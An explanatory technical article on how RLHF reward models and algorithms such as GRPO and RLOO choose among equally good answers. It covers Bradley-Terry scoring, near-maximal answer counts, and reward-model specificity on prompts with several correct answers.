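# How reward models and reinforcement learning choose among equally good answers

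## How reward models score open-ended answers and how training uses the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model's scores replace human ratings at this stage because people could not rate every answer that training produces.

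RLHF is one of several stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups it with instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking whether the answer is correct. RLHF is mostly used for qualities that are hard to check that way, such as style and readers' subtler preferences.

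Much of what people ask chatbots has no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 real queries and found 26,070 that have many good answers. One prompt they studied closely was "Write a metaphor about time". Time can be a river, a weaver, a thief or a glacier, and none of these is clearly the correct choice.

Language models nonetheless choose the river most of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 answers to this prompt from 15 recent models and recorded what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) Of the 617 answers that used only one metaphor, 85.1% used the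 river. Time is an extreme case, among the least diverse of the twelve topics they tried. But the other metaphors do appear, so the models can produce them.

### From pairwise choices to a score

Suppose an annotator reads a river metaphor and a weaver metaphor and picks the river. The pair enters the training data with the river marked "chosen" and the weaver marked "rejected". To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

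P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between the scores is the reward gap, δ. A gap of 0 means that people pick each answer half the time. People pick the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

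*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from a model of noisy choice. Each answer has a fixed worth r. A person perceives that worth plus some random error, and picks whichever answer seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of picking a over b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). This model assumes one scale of worth for everybody, so it cannot represent two tastes. If one reader loves weavers and another loves rivers, it treats their disagreement as error around a common value.

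The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. Training adjusts it to minimize the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over all the pairs in the data. This loss keeps falling as the gap widens, however wide it already is, so a single comparison can never teach the reward model that two answers are equal. Equality can only come from labels that pull in opposite directions. If a share p of annotators picks the river over the weaver, the average loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of log(p / (1 − p)). That is 0 for an even split, 0.08 for a split of 52 to 48, and 0.41 for 60 to 40.

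The Bradley-Terry formula can express indifference between two answers only when their scores are exactly equal. Differently worded answers produce different internal representations, so a learned function gives them different scores, apart from coincidences of rounding. As Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discretizing Reward Models*, the result is a strict total order, meaning that of any two answers to a prompt, one ranks above the other. This applies to a river metaphor and a weaver metaphor, and also to two river metaphors that say the same thing in different words.

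The scores have no natural zero because, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The constant can also differ between prompts, since the two answers in a training pair share a prompt. A score of 4.2 for a metaphor about time therefore means little without the scores of other metaphors about time.

### What training maximizes

The model in training is called the policy, written π, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for acting: given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible response y. Training starts from an existing model, the reference policy π_ref, which is most often the model that came out of instruction fine-tuning. The usual objective has two parts:

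J(π) = (expected reward of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expected reward is the average score the policy would get if it answered the prompt many times. Training that maximized only this average would favor a policy that always gives the single highest-scoring response.

The other part is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

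KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), summed over all responses y

The penalty is zero when the new policy and the reference policy are identical, and large when the new policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely give. Developers include it because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy trained only to maximize its scores can start repeating itself, switching languages or producing nonsense. Lambert reports, in the November 2026 revision of the book, that most RLHF implementations use such a penalty.

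The KL coefficient β sets how heavily divergence from the reference policy counts against reward. Suppose the reference policy answers with a river metaphor half of the time, and training produces a policy that always does, with the relative frequencies of the river metaphors unchanged. Every river response is now twice as probable, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics, the penalty for giving up every other metaphor is 0.028 units of reward. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that is the gap between two answers that people would pick 50.7% and 49.3% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller β, 0.001, as common, and at that value the penalty is 0.0007.

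The policy that maximizes J multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), up to a common constant. Gaps and penalties this small therefore matter, because when β is small, a small gap in score produces a large ratio of probabilities.

### How an algorithm applies the scores

Nobody can compute J over all possible responses, so training works from samples. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, goes through these steps for each prompt:

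1. Draw G responses from the current policy. (*DeepSeekMath* drew 64.)
2. Score each response with the reward model.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
5. Make responses with a positive result more probable and responses with a negative result less probable, in proportion to the size of the result.

The number that comes out of step 4 is the group-relative advantage:

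A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy, and the KL penalty is applied separately, after the advantages are calculated. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) compares the score with a prediction from another large network, which has to be trained to predict it. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory and computation that network would need.

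Subtracting the mean also removes any arbitrary constant that a reward model may add to all its scores for a prompt, leaving only how each response's score compares with the others in its group. The table shows this calculation for four responses to the time prompt, using invented scores.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 1.33 |
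| Time is a weaver | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| Time is a pickpocket | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Time is what clocks measure | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.72 | −3.20 |

The last response is not a metaphor, and the update correctly makes it less probable. The update makes all three metaphors more probable, but it reinforces the river more strongly than the pickpocket, whether or not any reader would call the river better.

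The last column shows REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the mean score of the other responses in the group from each score and does not divide by the standard deviation. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied RLOO to RLHF and found that it outperformed PPO across the models and datasets tested. Lambert shows that RLOO gives the same numbers as GRPO without the division, multiplied by G / (G − 1), which is 4/3 in the table. Within a single group, choosing between RLOO and GRPO changes only the overall size of the push. The choice matters more across prompts, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the differences in groups whose scores are close together.

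### Ties in quality and ties in score

Two answers tie in quality when neither is better than the other. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes prompts whose correct answers clearly tie. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, all equally good.

Whether two metaphors are equally good is less clear-cut, because readers' tastes differ. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each response and compared the averages, which can be close even when individual readers disagree sharply. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that quality comes in a finite number of levels, because people can't perceive very small differences. One could object that a 52 to 48 preference for river metaphors is still a preference and that a reward model should record it. Whether a small difference in score is an error or information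 depends largely on which of these views one takes.

An exact tie in score occurs when two answers receive the same reward. Exact ties are very common when a program does the grading, because every correct answer typically gets 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. They hardly ever happen with a learned reward model, where the usual case is a near-tie in score, a gap that is small but not zero.

Reward models use very different scales, so what counts as a small gap between two scores depends on the model. For the same prompt, Viswanathan and colleagues count two scores as equal if they differ by less than 3 on one reward model and by less than 0.008 on another. When two answers nearly tie, we cannot tell from the scores alone whether they are equally good or one is slightly better.

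When two answers are equally good but get different scores, the reward model in effect breaks the tie. A tie-break is arbitrary if it does not depend on quality, but it need not be random. A coin toss is both arbitrary and random, while choosing between equally good job applicants by alphabetical order is arbitrary but always puts Adams ahead of Zhang.

Reward models normally favor the same one of two equally good answers every time, rather than choosing at random, because they give the same prompt and response the same score on every pass. Random errors would favor one answer in one update and the other in the next, and would largely cancel over many updates. A consistent gap in scores pushes the policy in the same direction each time, so the policy can learn the preference, and Viswanathan and colleagues argue that policies do. The preference can be arbitrary even if two independently trained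 reward models share it, because both may have learned it from the same kind of annotators.

When many answers are equally good, the one the trained model gives depends partly on the reference policy. Small gaps in the reward model's scores, and the algorithm that rescales them, may also affect the choice. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) sampled metaphors from a base version of Llama 3.1, which had undergone neither instruction fine-tuning nor RLHF, after giving it the opening words of an assistant-style reply. Rivers made up 87% of the metaphors for time, while the most common metaphor for language, a bridge, made up only 21%. A model can therefore strongly favor one answer before any reward model has scored anything, and training may then strengthen that preference, leave it unchanged or reverse it.

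## Counting the distinct answers that score near the maximum

A small gap in score can decide between two answers only when both score near the top. If one metaphor about time scored far above the rest, there would be no tie for training to break. The more answers score near the top, the more arbitrary the choice among them can be.

To count them, take a prompt x and a pool of responses to it, and let M be the highest score in the pool. The near-maximal region contains every response that scores at least M − ε, where ε is the tolerance. Next, sort the pool into semantic classes, so that ten wordings of "time is a river" form a single class. The near-maximal count is then

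N(ε) = the number of classes with at least one response y for which r(x, y) ≥ M − ε

At ε = 0 the count is 1, unless two classes tie exactly at the top. As ε grows, the count rises until it includes every class in the pool. How fast it rises depends on the scores and on how the person counting sets the tolerance, sorts responses into classes, and chooses responses for the pool.

### Six winners at Wimbledon

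Viswanathan and colleagues give a small example in which all three choices matter. They used two popular reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, to score eight answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019." Six of the eight answers are correct.

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | women's singles | about −4 to 1 | 0.074 |
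| Barbora Strýcová | women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | none | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | none | −21.9 | 0.031 |

The range for Halep's Skywork V1 score is inferred from the specificity reported for this example, 25% at a tolerance of 3. The specificity can be 25% only if Halep scores within 3 points of both Djokovic and Strýcová.

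All six winners answer the prompt equally well, but their Skywork V1 scores span at least 18 points. Strýcová and Hsieh won the women's doubles together, and their scores differ by 6.5 points. The next table counts the names that score within several tolerances of the maximum, treating each name as its own class.

| Tolerance | Count on Skywork V1 | Count on ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, a value of β used in training | 1, or 2 if Halep and Djokovic almost coincide | 5, including 1 wrong |
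| 10% of the range from lowest to highest score | 1 to 3, depending on Halep | 1 |
| 3 for Skywork V1, 0.008 for ArmoRM | 3 | 1 |
| 10 for Skywork V1, 0.08 for ArmoRM | 4 | 8, including 2 wrong |
| Just wide enough for all six winners | 7, including 1 wrong | 8, including 2 wrong |

No tolerance gives the correct count, six. On Skywork V1, Farah scores half a point below Sock, so any tolerance wide enough to include Farah also includes Sock. ArmoRM has the same problem because it scores Sock above both Farah and Cabal.

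The count is lower if we count titles instead of people. The six winners hold four titles between them, and the four names that score within 10 points of the top on Skywork V1 cover three of those titles. The pool also leaves out Latisha Chan and Ivan Dodig, who won the mixed doubles.

### Setting the tolerance

The simplest tolerance is a fixed number of score points, chosen separately for each reward model because their scales differ so much. On the Wimbledon question, a tolerance of 0.05 covers nearly the whole range of ArmoRM's scores but only an eighth of the gap between Djokovic and Strýcová on Skywork V1.

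A tolerance chosen for one model can still fail on a particular prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues use the tolerances in the table, 10 and 0.08, to group scores during training. They chose them with the help of 13 handwritten prompts, but 0.08 is wider than the whole range of ArmoRM's scores on the Wimbledon question.

A tolerance set as a share of the spread adjusts to each model and prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues treat two scores as equal in their benchmark tests if they differ by less than 10% of the spread for that prompt. They picked 10% because it gave the raw scores their best results in most settings. The weakness is that the spread depends on the worst answers in the pool. If someone added an answer that scored −50 to the Wimbledon pool, 10% of the spread would grow from a little over 2 points to about 5. The count on Skywork V1 would then be 3 wherever Halep's score fell in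 its range, even though the top scores had not changed.

Another option is to measure the reward model's own noise. Viswanathan and colleagues score each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the reward model's internal units, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. They use the variation among the four scores to estimate how uncertain the response's score is. They still set a limit in score points, and they group responses together if, for every pair, the probability that the gap is smaller than this limit exceeds a threshold (0.8 for Skywork V1 and ArmoRM).

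This kind of noise also differs from human indifference, because a consistent preference for Djokovic over Hsieh can still be arbitrary.

A tolerance of about β, the KL coefficient, identifies score differences that are mostly too small to affect training. In the policy that maximizes the usual objective, a gap of β makes the higher-scoring response e times (about 2.7 times) as probable relative to the other as it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.05, the gap of 0.4 between Djokovic and Strýcová multiplies their relative probability by e^8, or roughly 3,000. People may or may not be able to perceive differences smaller than β, so counting equally good answers requires a tolerance based on quality.

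Ranks don't depend on the reward's units, so stretching or shifting the raw scores would not change which responses count as near-maximal. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each response's raw score with a calibrated reward, which is the share of the policy's own responses that it beats, with a tie counting as half a win. The paper uses this to adapt training to the way a model will later be used, but the same quantity could define the near-maximal region, for example as all responses with a calibrated reward of at least 0.95.

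Exact ties aside, this region always holds the top 5% of the samples. Their scores might be within 0.01 of each other on one prompt and 10 points apart on another. A rank-based count can show how varied the best samples are, but not whether their scores are nearly equal.

An ideal tolerance exists in the simplified setting that Viswanathan and colleagues use for their proofs. In that setting, quality comes in levels, the average scores of neighboring levels are a distance s apart, and errors move each score up or down by at most s/2. The scores of the best answers then fill a band of width s, and the band for the next level begins where theirs ends. With many responses in the pool, a tolerance of s would include all of the best answers and no others, while a tolerance of s/2 would miss about half of the best responses if the errors are uniform. But s varies from prompt to prompt, and nobody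 observes it directly. The Wimbledon scores also don't fit this setting, because their errors are large enough to put a loser above a winner.

### Searching a wider pool

The count also depends on the maximum score M, which depends on the pool of answers considered. During training, that pool is the answers the current policy produces. A larger or more varied pool can contain a higher-scoring answer, which raises M and can mean that earlier answers no longer count as near the maximum.

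Nobody can score every possible response, but in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every one-token response with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

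Two of the reward models came from the same developer. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest at 4.56, followed by "felicity" at 4.47 and "sonder" (the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own) at 4.22. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest at 3.36, followed by "LOVE" at 3.25 and "LIFE" at 3.20.

These published scores let us count the one-token answers that score near the maximum. If words that differ only in capitalization or a leading space count as the same answer, the Gemma-based model has two words within 0.2 of its top score (love and felicity) and the Llama-based model has three (freedom, love and life). Within 0.5, the counts are five and four, out of vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.5 means that people would choose the higher-scoring word 62% of the time.

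The highest-scoring tokens can also include several spellings of the same word. Among tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share, the top 20 for a Skywork model built on Gemma represent seven distinct words, if "loved" counts as "love". The top 20 for ArmoRM represent twelve, including "harmony", "innovation", "laughter" and "knowledge".

Some answers that score near the maximum are bad. A Llama-based model from the developer of the "freedom" model ranked an end-of-text control token second and a fragment of computer code, ".Nullable", sixth. The number of answers near the maximum matches the number of good answers only as far as the reward model can recognize good answers.

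Allowing slightly longer answers raises the maximum a great deal. Christian and colleagues used the reward model's gradients to search for high-scoring strings of two or three tokens, this time without trying them all. The Gemma-based model that had given "LOVE" 4.56 gave it 9.05 when it was between pairs of asterisks, the usual markup for bold text. That increase of about 4.5 points is more than ten times the gap between love and wonder. The highest score they found was 9.45, for "LIFE" with a pair of asterisks in front and a period after it. Every one-token answer scores at least about 4.9 points below that, so none is near-maximal at a smaller tolerance.

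Searches over longer strings turned up text that hardly anyone would write. One of the best answers found began "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.**" If M comes from a string like this, the number of answers scoring near M has little to do with the answers a chatbot could give. For questions about training, it makes more sense to take the maximum over samples from the policy and report the number of samples.

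Reward models also differ in which answers they score highest. Christian and colleagues compared the ten models on about 7,500 people, things and concepts that users of a website, EloEverything, had ranked by choosing between pairs. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two reward models was 0.55, meaning they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Between a reward model and the human ranking, it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five of the models scored "Unconditional love" highest, but another scored "Sports bra" highest, and ArmoRM scored the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* highest. The website's users aren't a representative sample, so the comparison with humans is rough, but the disagreement among the models doesn't depend on the users' votes.

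*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested the same ten reward models on 54 variants of the one-word question. The ten highest-scoring tokens for Gemma-based models included an average of five words about relationships, such as "love" and "compassion", and none about individual achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 words about relationships and 2.33 about achievement or freedom. Two reward models could therefore have the same number of answers scoring near the maximum and still favor different answers.

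### Sorting answers into classes

It is fairly easy to tell which one-word answers are the same, but longer answers need a rule. A common approach is to convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and to treat two responses as the same if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above a threshold. Similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. The original *Artificial Hivemind* paper took a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that responses had converged.

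Schaeffer and colleagues tested how often two responses to the same prompt exceed that threshold despite using different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They found that 20% of these pairs exceeded 0.8 when a language model labeled the idea in each response, and 32% did when they instead clustered the embeddings and compared responses from different clusters. Two answers to one prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, which raises their similarity.

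A count that merged everything above 0.8 would therefore miss some classes. Ten responses with ten different ideas form 45 pairs, and at a rate of 20%, about nine of those pairs would look like repeats. Merging chains of similar responses (A with B, B with C, and so on) could then reduce the count from ten ideas to a few.

Embeddings can also produce counts that are too high, depending on the clustering algorithm. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three algorithms to 2,150 metaphors about time from the original paper's models. One found 4 clusters, another 5, and the third 42 or 44, depending on how many dimensions of the embeddings it used. Using a language model to label what each response compared time to gave 144 different comparisons. Excluding one model that answered with long brainstorming lists reduced that number to 78.

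Labels written by a language model are easier to check than embeddings, because a person can read the response and see whether the label fits. In a blind check of 100 of these responses, a second reader, also a language model, named a main comparison that matched a recorded one in 96 cases. But someone still has to decide how finely to divide the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues kept "glacier" apart from "river". In their set of 750 responses, the river metaphors alone expressed 49 different points about time, and each could count as a separate answer under a stricter rule.

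*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Under this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same response. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of responses by hand and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them. The model's labels matched the human labels on 79 of the remaining 100.

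To sort a set of responses, the method compares each new response with one random member of every existing class. The response joins the first class that the classifier accepts, or starts a new class if there is no match. The more classes there are, the more likely the classifier is to put a new idea into an existing class by mistake. Suppose the classifier wrongly matches 21% of pairs that are different, and its errors are independent. A response with a new idea would then have a 79% chance of being recognized as new when one class exists, but only a 31% chance when there are five. The procedure could therefore undercount most on the prompts with the most good answers.

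### Weighting classes by how common they are

N(ε) gives a class that appears once in a thousand samples the same weight as a class that appears 900 times. A weighted alternative is the exponential of the entropy:

N_eff = exp( −Σ p_c · log p_c )

Here p_c is the share of near-maximal responses that belong to class c, and the sum runs over all near-maximal classes. If k classes are equally common, N_eff is k. If one class has 99% of the responses and the other has 1%, N_eff is about 1.06.

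The two numbers can differ widely. Among the 617 answers that used only one metaphor for time, Schaeffer and colleagues found eleven different comparisons but an effective number of only 1.86, because the river comparison was so common. They included all responses, regardless of how a reward model would score them. A low N_eff with a high N(ε) would mean that many answers score well but the policy rarely gives most of them.

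Weighting also removes the need for a sharp cutoff at M − ε, because every response can be weighted by its probability under the policy that maximizes the training objective. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the eight Wimbledon names equally often and β is 0.05. ArmoRM's scores then give an effective number of about 7.3, so the optimal policy would still name almost everyone, including the two wrong players. Skywork V1's scores give a number between 1 and 2, depending on how close Halep's score is to Djokovic's. These figures use the raw scores, and an algorithm that rescales rewards would change them.

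### What a direct count would take

No published study appears to have directly counted the classes of answers that score near the maximum on open-ended prompts. Zhang and colleagues come closest, because they combine classes with reward scores. They drew ten responses per prompt from each of 20 models, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and converted the scores to whole numbers from 1 to 10. A model's utility is a weighted average of these numbers, in which a response scores zero if it repeats an earlier class and later responses get less weight.

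Their results show why counting classes without looking at scores isn't enough. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied responses, with 6.74 classes out of ten on average, but its utility was only 2.81. Gemma 2 2B had fewer classes, 5.66, but a higher utility, 4.63. Many of Llama's extra classes were evidently poor answers. Counting only the classes that scored 10 would have given roughly the number of distinct answers near the maximum, whereas utility combines the number of good classes with their quality and order.

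An experiment designed for the purpose could go as follows:

1. Choose open-ended prompts and draw a large number of responses to each from the reference policy, perhaps 1,000. Add answers from people and from other models, and keep track of where each one came from.
2. Sort the responses into classes with a language model, have people check a sample of the decisions, and repeat the sorting with finer and coarser classes.
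3. Write the same number of paraphrases for every class, and score them all with several reward models.
4. Plot N(ε) against ε for each reward model, and report N_eff alongside it. Repeat with smaller pools to see whether the count levels off as the pool grows.
5. Ask people to compare the near-maximal classes with one another.

The paraphrases in step 3 correct a bias toward common classes. N(ε) counts a class if even one of its responses scores near the maximum, and a common class has more chances to produce one. Of the 617 metaphors, 525 used the river and 24 used the weaver. If the scores in both classes followed the same normal distribution, we would expect the best river metaphor to score about 1.1 standard deviations above the best weaver metaphor, only because there are more river metaphors.

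The curve in step 4 would show how common near-ties are. If N(ε) stayed at 1 until ε was large compared with β, the reward model would have one clear favorite for that prompt. If N(ε) rose quickly, several answers would nearly tie. The curve would look the same if one of those answers were worse than the others, such as Jack Sock in a list with five Wimbledon champions, so the human comparisons in step 5 are needed to check whether the answers are equally good.

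## Different scores for equally good answers

Once people have judged which answers to a prompt are equally good, we can check whether a reward model scores them equally. Viswanathan and colleagues measure this separately from whether the model scores better answers above worse ones, because a model can do very well on one and badly on the other.

### Discriminative ability and specificity

Write u(a) for the true quality of an answer a, and r(a) for its score. For a tolerance ε, the two measures are

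D(ε) = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε | u(a) > u(b) )

Spec(ε) = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε | u(a) = u(b) )

where the vertical bar before u(a) means "given that". Discriminative ability, D, is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than the tolerance. Specificity, Spec, is the probability that two equally good answers score within the tolerance of each other, and oversensitivity is 1 − Spec. In medicine, a test's specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. A pair of equally good answers is like a healthy patient, and a gap between their scores is a false alarm.

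A larger tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have 100% specificity and zero discriminative ability, so neither number means much without the other.

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of pairs in which the order of the scores matches the order of quality. If a share q of the pairs are equally good, then

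accuracy = (1 − q) · D(0) + q · Spec(0)

Most benchmarks contain only pairs with a better and a worse answer. For these, q is 0, so accuracy equals D(0) and doesn't depend on specificity. Five of the six parts of RewardBench 2 work this way, with one correct answer and three wrong ones for each prompt.

Suppose we collect ten answers to "Name a color of the rainbow", seven correct and three wrong. They form 45 pairs: 21 with one correct and one wrong answer, and 24 with two correct or two wrong answers. A reward model that gives all ten answers different scores, and scores every correct answer above every wrong one, gets 100% on the 21 unequal pairs. If we count all 45 pairs and treat wrong answers as equally bad, its accuracy is 47%, because it gives different scores to equally good answers in the other 24 pairs.

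### How a perfect ranking can have low specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that high accuracy on unequal pairs doesn't guarantee high specificity. Their proof uses the quality levels introduced earlier. If u(y) is the number of an answer's level, its score is

r(y) = s · u(y) + d + η(y)

Here s is again the distance between levels, d is a constant for the prompt, and η is an error smaller than s/2 in either direction. An error this small can't move a score past the boundary of its level, so every better answer scores higher than every worse one, and discriminative ability at a tolerance of zero is 100%.

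The specificity calculation assumes that every error in this range is equally likely. If we measure the errors and the tolerance in units of s, the errors of two answers are two random numbers between −½ and ½, which we can picture as a point in a square with sides of length 1.

1. If the answers are equally good, the gap between their scores is the difference between their errors. It exceeds ε only in two opposite corners of the square, each a right triangle with legs of length 1 − ε. Together the triangles have an area of (1 − ε)², so Spec(ε) = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε).
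2. If one answer is a level better, its lead is 1 plus the difference between the errors. The lead is ε or less only in one corner, a triangle with legs of length ε, so D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2.
3. The average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε². It peaks at ε = 2/3, where it equals 5/6.

| Tolerance, in units of s | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
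| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 44% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

No tolerance can both tie equally good answers and separate them from worse ones, because an answer can score closer to a worse answer than to one of its equals. For example, with s = 1, a river metaphor might score 2.4, an equally good weaver metaphor 1.6, and a metaphor one level worse 1.4. A tolerance wide enough to tie the two good metaphors also ties the weaver metaphor with the worse one. A cutoff at 1.5 would sort all three correctly, but in practice nobody knows where the boundary between levels is.

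The 5/6 limit applies when every unequal pair comes from neighboring levels, which is always true when there are only two levels. Answers two or more levels apart are easier to separate. With three equally common levels, a third of the unequal pairs are two levels apart, and the best possible average rises to 7/8.

The limit also depends on the size of the errors. Viswanathan and colleagues describe spurious preferences as much smaller than differences in true quality, but their proof allows errors as large as possible without changing the ranking. If the errors were half that size, a tolerance of s/2 would give perfect scores on both measures. The 5/6 figure is therefore closer to a worst case for a reward model that ranks perfectly than to a limit on all reward models. At zero tolerance, however, the size of the errors doesn't matter, because a continuous error of any width gives a specificity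 of 0.

The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that average scores rise by the same amount from each level to the next and that the errors are equally large at every level. The authors call the second assumption unlikely to hold in practice. The error for any one answer is fixed, so the errors are random only because we draw the answers at random.

#### With Gaussian errors

Viswanathan and colleagues repeat the analysis with errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Large errors are now possible, so some worse answers outscore better ones and the ranking is no longer perfect. With two levels, and with ρ = s/σ, the measures become

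D(ε) = Φ( ρ(1 − ε)/√2 )

Spec(ε) = 2Φ( ερ/√2 ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and ε is again in units of s. The best tolerance, as long as it is below 1, is ½ + 2 log 2 / ρ².

| ρ | Discriminative ability at zero tolerance | Best tolerance | Average at the best tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 0.85 | 68% |
| 3.46 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 85% |
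| 6 | over 99.9% | 0.54 | 98% |

The middle row has the same error variance as the uniform case, and its best average is slightly above 5/6. With Gaussian errors, the average approaches 100% as the errors shrink, so there is no fixed ceiling. Specificity at zero tolerance is still 0 in every row.

The table also shows how little we can learn from accuracy. From the second row to the third, accuracy on unequal pairs rises by less than one percentage point, while the best average of the two measures rises by 13.

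### Testing reward models on prompts with several correct answers

The Ties section of RewardBench 2 tests reward models on questions like the one about the rainbow. Malik and colleagues wrote its 102 prompts by hand, with some help from AI models, and checked the answers themselves. They wanted to know whether a reward model avoids strong or arbitrary preferences among correct answers while clearly preferring any correct answer to any wrong one.

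The Ties score combines two tests, which a reward model either passes or fails on each prompt. The accuracy test requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong answer. The margin test requires the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer to be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, accuracy makes up 60% of the score and the margin 40%. Ties is one of six equally weighted parts of RewardBench 2, so the margin contributes about a fifteenth of a model's overall score.

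A prompt can pass the margin test even if its correct answers get different scores. Suppose a reward model gives 9 to red and 5 to violet, both correct, and 0 to brown, the nearest wrong answer. The prompt passes because the 4-point gap between the correct answers is smaller than the 5-point gap between violet and brown. But on the Bradley-Terry scale, a 4-point gap means people would choose red over violet 98% of the time.

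Viswanathan and colleagues object that this allowance may not suit reinforcement learning, where algorithms compare each answer's score with a baseline. If the policy already names only real colors, the group contains no wrong answers, so the 5-point lead over brown has no effect. A group of one red and one violet has an average score of 7, so training makes red more probable and violet less probable.

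A prompt passes the margin criterion exactly when there is a tolerance at which all its correct answers tie with one another and none ties with a wrong answer. That tolerance can differ from prompt to prompt, and finding it requires knowing which answers are correct.

Viswanathan and colleagues scored the same prompts with four open reward models: GRM, ArmoRM and two versions of Skywork. The tolerance is again 10% of the spread for each prompt. The first two columns of figures are shares of pairs, and the last two are shares of prompts.

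| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability | Prompts passing accuracy | Prompts passing margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% | 98.1% | 88.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 41.4% | 97.0% | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% | 93.3% | 68.6% | 20.6% |

Skywork V1 comes close to the situation in the proof, since it ranked all the correct answers above all the wrong ones on 101 of the 102 prompts. Yet when two answers were equally good by the benchmark's labels, their scores differed by more than the tolerance 58% of the time. On about half the prompts, any tolerance large enough to tie the correct answers would also have tied one of them with a wrong answer.

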